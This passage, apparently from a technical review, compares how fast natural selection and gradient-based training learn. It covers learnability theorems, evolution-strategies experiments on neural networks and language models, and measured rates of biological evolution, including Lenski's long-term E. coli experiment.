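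A minibatch gradient can reveal more because it contains information about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out when that information survives rounding. It considers batches of b examples, with each slope limited to between −1 and 1 and rounded to a multiple of ρ. Each example has a weight of only 1/b in the average, so coarse rounding can erase its effect.

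What gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in its gradients. If b × ρ is below 1/8, it can match any polynomial-time algorithm that learns from individual examples, so it can learn parity. If b × ρ² is much larger than the logarithm of the input size n, it can learn only what can be learned from Kearns's statistical queries. What it can learn between these limits is unknown. A batch of 1,000 examples needs about 13 binary digits of precision to meet the first condition, and a batch of a million needs about 23. Abbe and colleagues point out that engineers often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision.

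The table shows what each process can learn in polynomial time with the most favourable design of mutations or network.

| Task | Mutation and selection | Gradient descent, large batches and coarse rounding | Gradient descent, fine rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that require several conditions, all inputs equally common | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear separators, unknown mix of inputs | Only with a nonlinear score | Yes | Yes |
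| Parity of a hidden subset | No | No | Yes |

The result for fine rounding needs a very unusual network, whose starting weights already contain the learning algorithm and whose updates only supply it with data. Abbe and colleagues stress that this looks nothing like current deep learning. The theorem shows that gradient descent can use information that selection never receives, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn a parity of 50 bits.

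### Continuous traits and recombination

Many biological responses vary continuously, such as how much of a protein a cell makes at given concentrations of several others. *Evolvability of Real Functions* (Paul Valiant, 2014) extends the theory to such responses. Valiant proved that linear functions and polynomials of any fixed degree are evolvable for any distribution of inputs if the loss is convex, which makes it a bowl-shaped function of the polynomial's coefficients.

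The general proof uses mutations that carry out a sophisticated optimisation algorithm, which Paul Valiant concedes is not a convincing account of biology. For squared error, he proved that a much simpler process also works, in which a parent has many offspring, each mutated in a random direction, and the fittest survives. The degree of the polynomial must be fixed because the number of coefficients grows rapidly with it. With 100 inputs, a polynomial of degree 3 has about 177,000 coefficients, and one of degree 10 has about 47 trillion.

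Recombination can greatly reduce the number of generations. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives a theorem by Kanade that if an algorithm can learn the target in T rounds, making many correlational queries at the same time in each, a population with recombination can reach it in about T log²(n/ε) generations. One round is enough for the rules that require several conditions, because the algorithm can test every condition at once. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 280 generations, compared with 17,000 for Leslie Valiant's method, ignoring constant factors in both.

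The theorem, like MacKay's result on sex and information, shows a gain per generation, which does not necessarily mean fewer evaluations. Recombination also does not make parity evolvable. Paul Valiant notes that the original model can already represent a whole population as one long genome, with recombination as a kind of mutation.

### The search for a new gene

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long evolution takes to discover a DNA sequence with a new function. In its main model, an asexual population tries one mutation at a time on a sequence of length L. Any sequence that differs from an ideal one in at most a fraction c of its positions performs the function, and all other sequences are equally fit. The expected search time grows exponentially with L if c is below 3/4 and polynomially if c is above 3/4.

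The threshold for the share of wrong letters a sequence can tolerate is three-quarters, because DNA has four letters and a random sequence has the wrong one in about three-quarters of its positions. Mutation pushes the population towards that level. If half the letters are wrong, a random mutation is three times as likely to spoil a correct letter as to repair a wrong one. If a function needs at least half of 1,000 letters to be correct, only about one sequence in 10^64 performs it. Bacteria that divide every 20 to 30 minutes would have had at most about 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years. Running independent searches in parallel does not make the time feasible if they start far from the target, even if the number of searches grows polynomially with the length of the sequence.

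Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al*, called the paper's arguments trivial and perhaps tautological. The criticism is fair for the flat landscape, where selection gives no guidance until the search has succeeded. If every correct letter raised fitness and the population kept every improvement, it would find the ideal sequence of 1,000 letters after about 22,000 mutations. But Chatterjee and colleagues also prove a similar threshold for some landscapes that slope towards the target, so the result does not depend entirely on the landscape being flat.

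"The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation" also describes a mechanism that makes the search time polynomial. Suppose gene duplication repeatedly produces sequences that are only k mutations from the target. Most of these copies drift away, but a few reach the target. For a sequence of length L = 1,000 and k = 2, the chance that a copy's next two mutations are exactly right is 2/(3L)², or one in 4.5 million. The number of copies needed grows as L^k, which is polynomial as long as k is fixed. Starting near the target only once is not enough, because the expected time for any single search is still exponential.

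According to Chatterjee and colleagues, recombination shortens a search by at most a factor proportional to L. This is consistent with Kanade's theorem, under which recombination cuts the number of generations by a factor of about 60 in the example above. A speedup of this size is far too small to make an exponentially long search feasible.

### Climbing without reaching a peak

A population may also take exponential time to reach a local fitness peak, the top of the hill it is already climbing. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, attributes this to epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on other genes. A population can reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps on what Kaznatcheev calls easy landscapes, but not in any feasible time on hard ones.

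Epistasis can lengthen the path to the fittest genome. Suppose genes A, B and C each have an old and a new variant, and the fittest genome combines the new A and B with the old C. It is only two mutations away from the ancestor, but if the new A and the new B are each harmful on their own, the population may have to acquire the new C first, then the new B, then the new A, and finally return to the old C. With eight genes, a path without shortcuts can have up to 98 steps, even though no two genomes differ by more than eight mutations. The maximum roughly doubles with each extra gene.

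The broadest version of Kaznatcheev's result covers every evolutionary process, but it depends on an unproved conjecture that no efficient algorithm can always find a local optimum. If the conjecture is true, a population on a hard landscape can keep improving almost indefinitely, even if its environment never changes. The time it takes to reach a local optimum is then a poor measure of how fast it evolves.

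Gradient descent on a smooth loss reaches a point where the slope is small fairly quickly. If the curvature never exceeds 1 and the learning rate is 1, each update lowers the loss by at least half the square of the slope. A loss that starts at 1 and cannot go below 0 must therefore reach a point with a slope under 0.01 within 20,000 updates, regardless of the number of parameters, N. That point may still be a poor solution or a saddle point. The advantage comes partly from having continuous parameters, because small mutations on the same loss also follow the slope, though up to about N times more slowly.

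### Worst cases and real cases

The parity theorem shows that no scheme of mutations can efficiently reach every possible parity function, but it does not show that any organism needs to compute one. Leslie Valiant answers the objection that parity is biologically unnatural by saying that the theory predicts this, because evolution cannot depend on such functions. The prediction is hard to test because biologists can observe only the functions that did evolve.

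Evolution can also reach a difficult function in stages, each with its own target. The parity of 50 bits can be computed as a chain of 49 two-bit parities, each easy to evolve. If every intermediate result benefited the organism, selection could build the chain one step at a time. Leslie Valiant thinks complex mechanisms generally evolve this way, and suggests that this explains why organisms consist of many small modules. The theory does not determine how often an environment rewards the right intermediate steps.

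Growth rates can also be misleading at realistic problem sizes. At n = 1,000, the exponential 1.01^n is about 21,000, while the polynomial n^6 is 10^18. The practical importance of these theorems therefore depends on constants that the proofs rarely determine.

Kaznatcheev proposes candidates for hard landscapes in single genes, microbes and animals that learn, but leaves open how common such landscapes are in nature. There is similar uncertainty about neural networks. Some measurements suggest that their losses have low effective rank, which would make them much easier to search than the worst case. Abbe and colleagues suggest studying narrower classes of networks and starting weights, because a theory that allows any network cannot explain which problems ordinary deep learning will solve.

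## Experiments that train neural networks by evolutionary methods

Most large experiments that compare training with and without gradients use an evolution strategy (ES). In 2017, ES could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognise handwritten digits. Since 2025, it has matched or beaten standard methods at adapting language models with billions of parameters, sometimes with only 30 evaluations per step.

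The recent experiments mostly compare evolution strategies (ES) with reinforcement learning, which has no exact gradient either, and they start from networks that gradient descent has already trained. These two differences matter more than the reduction in the compute ES needs.

### The evolution-strategy estimator

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version on which most later work builds. At each step, the program draws n random perturbations. Each perturbation ε is a list of N independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program adds σ times each perturbation to the parameters θ, measures the fitness F, and calculates

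estimated gradient = (1 / nσ) × sum of F(θ + σε) × ε

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × estimated gradient

For example, suppose a single parameter θ is 3, the fitness is −θ², σ is 0.1 and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. The fitness is −9.61 at θ = 3.1 and −8.41 at θ = 2.9. The estimate is (−9.61 + 8.41) / 0.2 = −6, which is the exact slope.

With many parameters, the estimate is right only on average. If σ is small, that average is the gradient, for the same reason that small random mutations follow the slope on average. With a larger σ, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed fitness, which is the fitness averaged over the perturbed networks. It therefore works even if the fitness changes in jumps and has no slope.

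Salimans and colleagues evaluated perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, to reduce noise. They also gave all the machines the same random-number seeds, so each machine could reconstruct the others' perturbations and only had to send its scores.

The estimate also contains random movement in the other N − 1 directions. The total length of this movement is about √(N/n) times that of the gradient, so the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is about

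√(n / (n + N))

where n counts independent directions. With a million parameters and 100 directions, the correlation is 1%.

### Handwritten digits

The figure of 1,000 comes from OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post about the same work. The post mentions preliminary experiments on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but doesn't give the size of the network or the unit for the figure.

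Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the same task in more detail, with a network of about 3.3 million parameters. At each update they computed both the true minibatch gradient and the ES estimate. The correlation between the two was 3.9% with 10,000 offspring per update and reached 20% with about 274,000. The formula above gives both values if the offspring came in mirrored pairs, since 10,000 offspring then cover only 5,000 directions.

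The network learned well even from a poor estimate of the gradient. After 2,000 updates, ES with 10,000 offspring classified 97.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.7% for gradient descent. To predict how ES would perform in longer runs, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the true gradient until its correlation matched that of ES. This reproduced the learning curve of ES almost exactly, including its small fluctuations, and was much faster to run. After 40,000 updates, simulations with a correlation of 4% reached 98.4% accuracy and those with a correlation of 20% reached 99.0%, close to the 99.1% of ordinary gradient descent.

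Matching gradient descent thus took about 274,000 evaluations per update. Since a gradient update takes about as much arithmetic as three evaluations, the speed ratio is about 91,000 per FLOP. The ratio per evaluation is a twelfth of N, the factor expected from Hinton's argument. One reason it is lower is that gradient descent's direction is noisy: the gradients of two random minibatches had a correlation of only 39%. The ratio also depends on the accuracy required. If 98.4% is enough, evolution can use 10,000 evaluations per update, or about 3,300 times the arithmetic of gradient descent.

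### Why reinforcement learning is a different contest

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, such as moves in a video game, and receives a reward. Backpropagation cannot trace the reward back to the network's parameters because the program has no differentiable formula for the game. Policy gradients, a common family of methods, make the network's choices partly random, run many games, and then use backpropagation to make the actions from high-scoring games more likely.

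Policy gradients are therefore also estimated from samples, and the estimates can be very noisy. If a player wins after 1,000 moves, the final score is not enough to tell which moves helped. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a simple policy gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves, whereas the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on it. Practical methods reduce the noise by giving less weight to delayed rewards or by training a second network to predict them, but both can bias the estimate.

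Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with A3C, a gradient-based method, on 51 Atari games. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used 1 billion frames of play, compared with 320 million for A3C, but about the same amount of network computation, because it needed no backward passes and no second network. A3C was therefore about 3 times as fast as ES per frame and about equally fast per FLOP. On six simulated robots, ES needed between 0.3 and 8 times as many time steps as TRPO, another gradient-based method, to reach TRPO's final performance.

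ES took less elapsed time than A3C because many machines could work in parallel with little communication. According to OpenAI, ES took one hour per Atari game on 720 processor cores, while A3C took a day on 32. ES therefore finished in 1/24 of the time while using about the same amount of processor time (720 core-hours, compared with 768 for A3C).

### Language models and populations of 30

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, using backpropagation to compute an exact gradient for each minibatch. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks. If the only feedback is whether a final answer is correct, engineers usually fine-tune with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each question and gradient descent makes the above-average ones more likely. PPO, an older method, usually needs a second network to predict rewards.

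In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune every parameter of seven language models. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each update used only 30 perturbed models. Every model gave its most probable answer, so differences in score came only from the parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models.

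| Model | Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models with the same settings, while Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. They also report that ES needed fewer samples, which would put the speed ratio below 1 when measured in samples.

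Some of this lead may reflect weak results for reinforcement learning, because later work found a much smaller gap. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, again with 30 perturbations. On Countdown, its accuracy started at 20.5% and reached 74.5% with GRPO, 75.1% with 100 updates of ES and 78.6% with 300. On the three other tasks, in mathematics, chemistry and reading, 300 updates of ES beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5 percentage points.

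### EGGROLL and very large populations

Populations of 30 are convenient partly because large ones are slow on ordinary hardware. Every offspring has its own version of every weight matrix, so a GPU (the chip commonly used for training) spends most of its time moving numbers instead of multiplying them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL to avoid this. In its simplest form, EGGROLL builds each perturbation of a matrix by multiplying one random column by one random row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers per offspring instead of 16.8 million. All the offspring share one large multiplication by the original matrix, and each adds a small correction.

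EGGROLL uses rank-one perturbations, the most restricted kind, but the sum of many of them can change a matrix in any direction. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, it trained more than a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model on a GPU without training it.

Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small network from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The network had six layers of width 256 and 8-bit integer weights. The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, but each update always used 16 sequences of text. The best loss was 3.40 bits per byte, and a population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation and plain stochastic gradient descent, reached 3.58.

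The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. This factor is far smaller than the population size, probably because integer arithmetic takes little compute and a batch of only 16 sequences leaves much of a GPU idle. The factor is only a rough guide to the speed ratio, since the two networks had different designs and the transformer was not trained with Adam. The experiment shows that ES can learn more from a limited amount of text by using more computation.

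EGGROLL did better in fine-tuning. With equal hardware and time, it brought an RWKV model with 1.5 billion parameters to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. The speed ratio in elapsed time was therefore below 1. But EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel for each of its 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 for each of its 915. EGGROLL produced about 11 times as many answers in the same time, so GRPO may still have learned more from each one. RWKV is unusually well suited to large populations because it uses little memory per answer. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

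### Cheaper evaluations, but not fewer

EGGROLL does not remove the dependence on the number of parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error of its estimate for a fitness that is locally a straight slope. For a square matrix of width w and n rank-one perturbations, each evaluated with its mirror image,

squared error / squared length of the gradient = (w² + 1 + 2(2w + 1)) / n

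Ordinary ES has the same error without the last term. At a width of 4,096, that term adds only 0.098%, so rank-one perturbations are almost as accurate as ordinary ES. But w² is the number of parameters in the matrix, so for this one matrix it would take about 17 million perturbations to make the error as small as the gradient itself.

Kaya and Hashemi then improved the estimator. Their version, LOO-ROLL, drops the mirror images and compares each score with the average of the rest of the population. The same number of evaluations then covers twice as many directions, and the squared error falls by half. They tested it in fourteen settings on models with up to 14 billion parameters. With equal numbers of evaluations and updates, the more accurate estimate made no clear difference in thirteen of the settings.

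Given equal time, LOO-ROLL used the time it saved to make more updates, and it was clearly better in eleven settings. In runs of about 29 hours on the largest model, it made 523 updates instead of 200, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. In this kind of fine-tuning, making more updates therefore helped much more than making each update more accurate.

### Why a population of 30 can be enough

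With 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the correlation between the gradient estimated by evolution strategies (ES) and the true gradient is less than 0.0001. There are three main explanations for why ES still works.

According to Hoy and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that fitness curves in only a few directions during fine-tuning, so most random movement has little effect on the score. Salimans and colleagues had already pointed out that the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of a problem's difficulty. Giving a linear model two copies of every input doubles its parameters but makes the problem no harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once its noise and learning rate are adjusted.

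Another explanation is that good solutions are common near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random perturbations to Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of perturbations that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. Most improvements were specialised, and a change that helped with arithmetic might harm chemistry. They then tested a method with no sequential updates, in which they kept the best 50 of 5,000 random perturbations and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. With equal training FLOPs, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES.

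The vote takes 50 times as much compute per answer. Gan and Isola also found that part of the gain came from better-formatted answers instead of better reasoning. Their result still suggests that pretraining makes the remaining search easy for many methods. In a small experiment with curves instead of text, random guessing failed without pretraining and worked after pretraining on a variety of curves.

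However, ES can improve even when every offspring is worse than its parent, so good solutions nearby cannot be the whole explanation. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. At the start of training, many of the 30 offspring beat the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving.

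Suppose the parent solves 60% of the puzzles and its offspring solve between 48% and 52%. All perturbations of 7 billion parameters have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the offspring's scores by a similar amount, and the difference between 48% and 52% still contains information about the slope. ES moves slightly towards the better offspring and away from the worse ones. Because of averaging, this move was only about an eleventh as long as a single perturbation at the settings used. The drop in score from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the new parent's drop is less than 1% of the offspring's.

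Dailey and colleagues express the balance as

average gain per update ≈ αqg − α²T / (2n)

Here α is the learning rate, g is the length of the gradient, and T is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The factor q lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly the scores reveal the slope. It is low for very small perturbations, because tiny parameter changes alter a model's score erratically, and for very large ones, because curvature obscures the slope. In their tests, a σ of 0.001 therefore trained the model better than 0.0001, even though the smaller perturbations produced better offspring.

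A larger population reduces only the second term. Once that term is small, extra offspring hardly help. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain levelled off at about 30 offspring, which agrees with the results of LOO-ROLL. A higher learning rate α raises this number because it makes the second term larger.

This explanation is closely related to low-dimensional curvature. If q is 1, the best learning rate is ng/T, and the gain is g²/(2T) per evaluation. In that case, if the population is smaller than the effective rank, ES is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about that rank, which matches Whitelam's formula up to a constant. A population of 30 is therefore plausible for a model with billions of parameters if the effective rank is low, but would be far too small if the loss curved equally in every direction.

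The three explanations may apply at different times. The dense-solutions explanation fits the early updates, when many offspring improve on the parent, and the balance of noise and curvature explains the later progress. As a test, Dailey and colleagues replaced averaging with a short step towards the best of the 30 offspring. The model still improved, but more slowly.

### The cost of random movement

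In the model with 7 billion parameters, ES moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient. This is a ratio of distances, not speeds, because the irrelevant movement requires no extra evaluations, although it can still do harm.

Hoy and colleagues show that the irrelevant movement adds up as a random walk. After t updates,

squared distance from the starting point ≈ α²tN / n

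With a learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the formula predicts that ES moves the model a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the model only 1.0 and 1.8 units on the same tasks, yet reached similar accuracy. The two methods changed the model in nearly perpendicular directions, but models on the straight line between their solutions also performed well. Most of the distance ES covers is therefore irrelevant to the tasks.

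Training with evolution strategies (ES) can also affect a model's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with ES and risen by 0.8 with GRPO, a gradient-based method. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Earlier training can also be lost. In a single run with a Llama model, ES raised accuracy on Countdown, one of the four tasks, to 37.4%, but accuracy fell to 20.3% after training on the other three. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

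According to Hoy and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues (2026) also found that ES causes substantial forgetting in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and attributed the forgetting to ES's larger and less concentrated changes. A comparison of progress on only one task will therefore overstate how well ES works if the model also has to keep its other abilities. Larger populations would reduce the drift but would require more evaluations per update.

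### The speed ratio in each experiment

In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the evolutionary method was faster.

| Experiment | Gradient-based method | Unit | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, digits | Backpropagation | Not given | Up to 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, digits | Backpropagation | Evaluation | 274,000 |
| The same | Backpropagation | FLOP | 91,000 |
| Salimans and colleagues, Atari | A3C | Frame of play | About 3 |
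| The same | A3C | FLOP | About 1 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, pretraining | Backpropagation, different network | GPU-hour | Up to about 180 |
| The same, fine-tuning of RWKV | GRPO | Elapsed time | Below 1 |
| Gan and Isola, random guessing | PPO and GRPO | FLOP of training | About 1 |

Gradient-based training was between about a hundred and a few hundred thousand times faster than evolutionary methods when backpropagation supplied an exact minibatch gradient, but the two were roughly equal when the gradient-based method had to learn from sampled rewards. The fine-tuning results therefore do not contradict the theory that exact gradients are much faster. But they show that Hinton's factor of N can be far too high in practice, since a population of 30 would be hopeless if all of the several billion parameters mattered equally.

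### How these algorithms differ from natural selection

OpenAI warned in 2017 that, despite its name, evolution strategies (ES) has very little to do with biological evolution. At every step, an ES program combines hundreds or thousands of individuals into a single new parent, which Zhang and colleagues note does not happen in nature. The exact value of each perturbation is also available to the program, so it can subtract the perturbations of the worst offspring, whereas an animal that fails to breed just leaves no descendants.

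The program also creates new variation of a tuned size at each step and usually tests all the offspring on the same problems. Living populations have neither advantage, so ES should be faster per evaluation than natural selection on the same network would be.

Genetic algorithms are closer to biological evolution. Zhang and colleagues cite their own work on a simple genetic algorithm that was competitive with reinforcement learning on some Atari games. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a genetic algorithm fine-tuned about 9.5 million parameters of a language model and did worse than Adam.

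In one respect, fine-tuning may resemble natural selection more than training from scratch does, because a living population also starts from organisms that already work. But the pretrained language models were built by gradient descent, not by earlier rounds of selection as those organisms were. The fine-tuning experiments therefore measure how fast ES can improve a working model, not how fast it could build one, which is a much larger task.

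## Rates of evolution measured in living populations

Biologists can also measure the speed of evolution without a computer model. They have compared fossils millions of years apart, followed laboratory bacteria for more than 82,000 generations, and recorded the lifetime offspring of wild birds and mammals. Evolution looks almost stationary in some of these measurements, while others suggest that selection raises fitness by 10% or more in one generation.

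### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949 as a unit for changes in size. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, per million years:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / time in millions of years

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, recounts that Haldane found a rate of about 0.04 darwins for fossil horses, or roughly 4% per million years.

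Selection acts once per generation and can only use the variation that a population has, but the darwin takes no account of either. Gingerich therefore prefers the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation:

rate in haldanes = ln(x₂/x₁) / (s × number of generations)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the trait within the population. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* uses darwins instead, partly because published studies do not always give the standard deviation.

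Gingerich's example is human height. Suppose the average rises from 170.7 to 171.6 cm in one generation, so that its logarithm rises from 5.140 to 5.145, and s is 0.05. The rate is 0.005/0.05, or 0.1 haldanes. If the generation lasts 20 years, which is 0.00002 million years, the same change is 0.005/0.00002, or 250 darwins. In general,

haldanes = darwins × generation time in millions of years / s

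For mice with the same s and a generation of two months, 0.1 haldanes would be 30,000 darwins.

People grew taller by less than a centimetre per generation, but in darwins this is more than 6,000 times Haldane's rate for horses. Gingerich does not claim that evolution caused the increase, since better nutrition could explain it.

### Why rates fall over longer intervals

The height example covers one generation, and Haldane's horses covered 5 to 14 million years. Gingerich found that, in general, measured rates are lower over longer intervals. Typical rates are between 0.01 and 0.1 haldanes over 10 to 100 generations. They fall from about 0.01 to a millionth of a haldane as the interval increases from a hundred to a million generations. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* gives a range of 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins for 503 biological rates, a factor of about 100 million.

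One explanation is that evolution often reverses direction, and a long interval averages over the reversals. Suppose a trait moves by exactly 0.1 standard deviations in every generation. The rate that a biologist would measure depends on how the steps add up:

| Direction of the steps | Rate over 1 generation | Over about 100 | Over about 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
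| Random | 0.1 | About 0.01 | About 0.001 |
| Alternating | 0.1 | At most 0.001 | At most 0.00001 |

On a graph of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, these cases have slopes of 0, −½ and −1. Gingerich found slopes of −1.02 for fossils and −1.05 for changes within historical times, both close to the −1 of the alternating case.

Steady selection gives a very different result. In an experiment that Gingerich reanalysed, the geneticist Douglas Falconer bred six lines of mice for high body weight over 23 generations. The average rate was 0.11 haldanes for single generations and hardly changed over longer intervals.

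Such a rate cannot last, because bodies have physical limits. The smallest living mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, a difference of roughly 100 standard deviations. A lineage evolving at 0.1 haldanes in a constant direction would cross that whole range in 1,000 generations. Gingerich estimates that even random steps of that size would fill the range in about 65,000 generations. Mammals have had about 10 million generations since the dinosaurs died out, so most change over that time must have cancelled out.

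The pattern is also partly arithmetic. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, point out that a rate is a change divided by a time, so it falls over longer intervals unless the change grows at least in proportion to the time. A slope of −1 means only that the total change is unrelated to the length of the interval. They found a slope of −1.02 in 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, and a slope of −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1, for changes within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish. These single-generation changes cannot be evolution from one generation to the next, so the slope alone is poor evidence about how evolution works.

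This weakens one of Gingerich's conclusions. He extended the lines on his graphs to an interval of one generation and inferred that populations typically change by 0.2 standard deviations or more per generation. But if the slope is −1, the rate at one generation equals the typical total change over any interval. Samples that differ by half a standard deviation after 1,000 generations would give a one-generation rate of 0.5 haldanes, even if the population had never moved that far in one generation. Falconer's mice are better evidence of how far selection can move a population in a generation, although a breeder chose the parents.

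According to *Three modes of evolution* (2024), changes in fossils are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Two biologists could therefore both correctly measure a change of one standard deviation, one over 10 generations and the other over a million, and get rates of 0.1 and 0.000001 haldanes. Estimates of evolution's speed relative to gradient descent would differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which rate they used. The short-term rate better indicates how fast selection can move a population in a constant direction, which is closer to what gradient descent does on a fixed loss.

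### Lenski's bacteria

Darwins and haldanes measure how much a trait changes, not whether the organism improves. The best long record of improvement comes from 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 from nearly identical ancestors. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). The bacteria grow a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive.

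*Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment passed 82,500 generations in November 2025. For a species with a 20-year generation, that many generations would take 1.65 million years.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let them compete in the usual medium, and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. If the reference is the ancestor, a fitness of 1.7 means the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor.

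Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. One levels off at a fitness of about 1.70:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

The other is a power law, which slows down but has no upper limit:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

where w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The power law fitted much better. When they used only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately, whereas the other curve predicted too little improvement. The power law gives these values:

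| Generation | Fitness | Average gain per 1,000 generations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.188 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 0.030 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.006 |

Fitness rose about 30 times faster per generation in the first 1,000 generations than between generations 10,000 and 50,000. If the formula continues to hold, fitness will reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers.

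Lenski and colleagues tested the power law against new data from more than 1,100 competitions. They could use only nine populations, because the other three had changed in ways that ruled out the standard test. One, for example, had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the medium. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a limit had predicted 1.3%. The bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in a constant environment, if anything slightly faster than the power law predicted.

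Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from a model in which fitness gains slow because useful mutations in different lineages compete and because each mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fitter. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between explanations, because even models in which mutations do not directly affect one another's value can produce such a curve.

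The size of the gains also depends on the experiment. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* attributes the fairly small gains in Lenski's experiment to a benign environment and an ancestor that was probably already well adapted to laboratories. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that bacteria in a separate experiment with several nutrients gained 0.32 in fitness over 1,000 generations, about 1.7 times the gain in Lenski's. Their progress also slowed, and the rate in the second 500 generations was only 40% of the rate in the first 500.

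Bacteria with higher relative fitness can still do worse in other ways. *The stagnation paradox* notes that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. Some results also depend on how fitness is defined. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated the results per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the 12 populations differed at almost every time point.

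### Selection in wild birds and mammals

Biologists can estimate the additive genetic variance in relative fitness in wild animals such as deer, whose ancestors cannot be revived for comparison with their descendants. By Fisher's theorem, this variance equals the proportional gain in mean fitness that selection produces in one generation.

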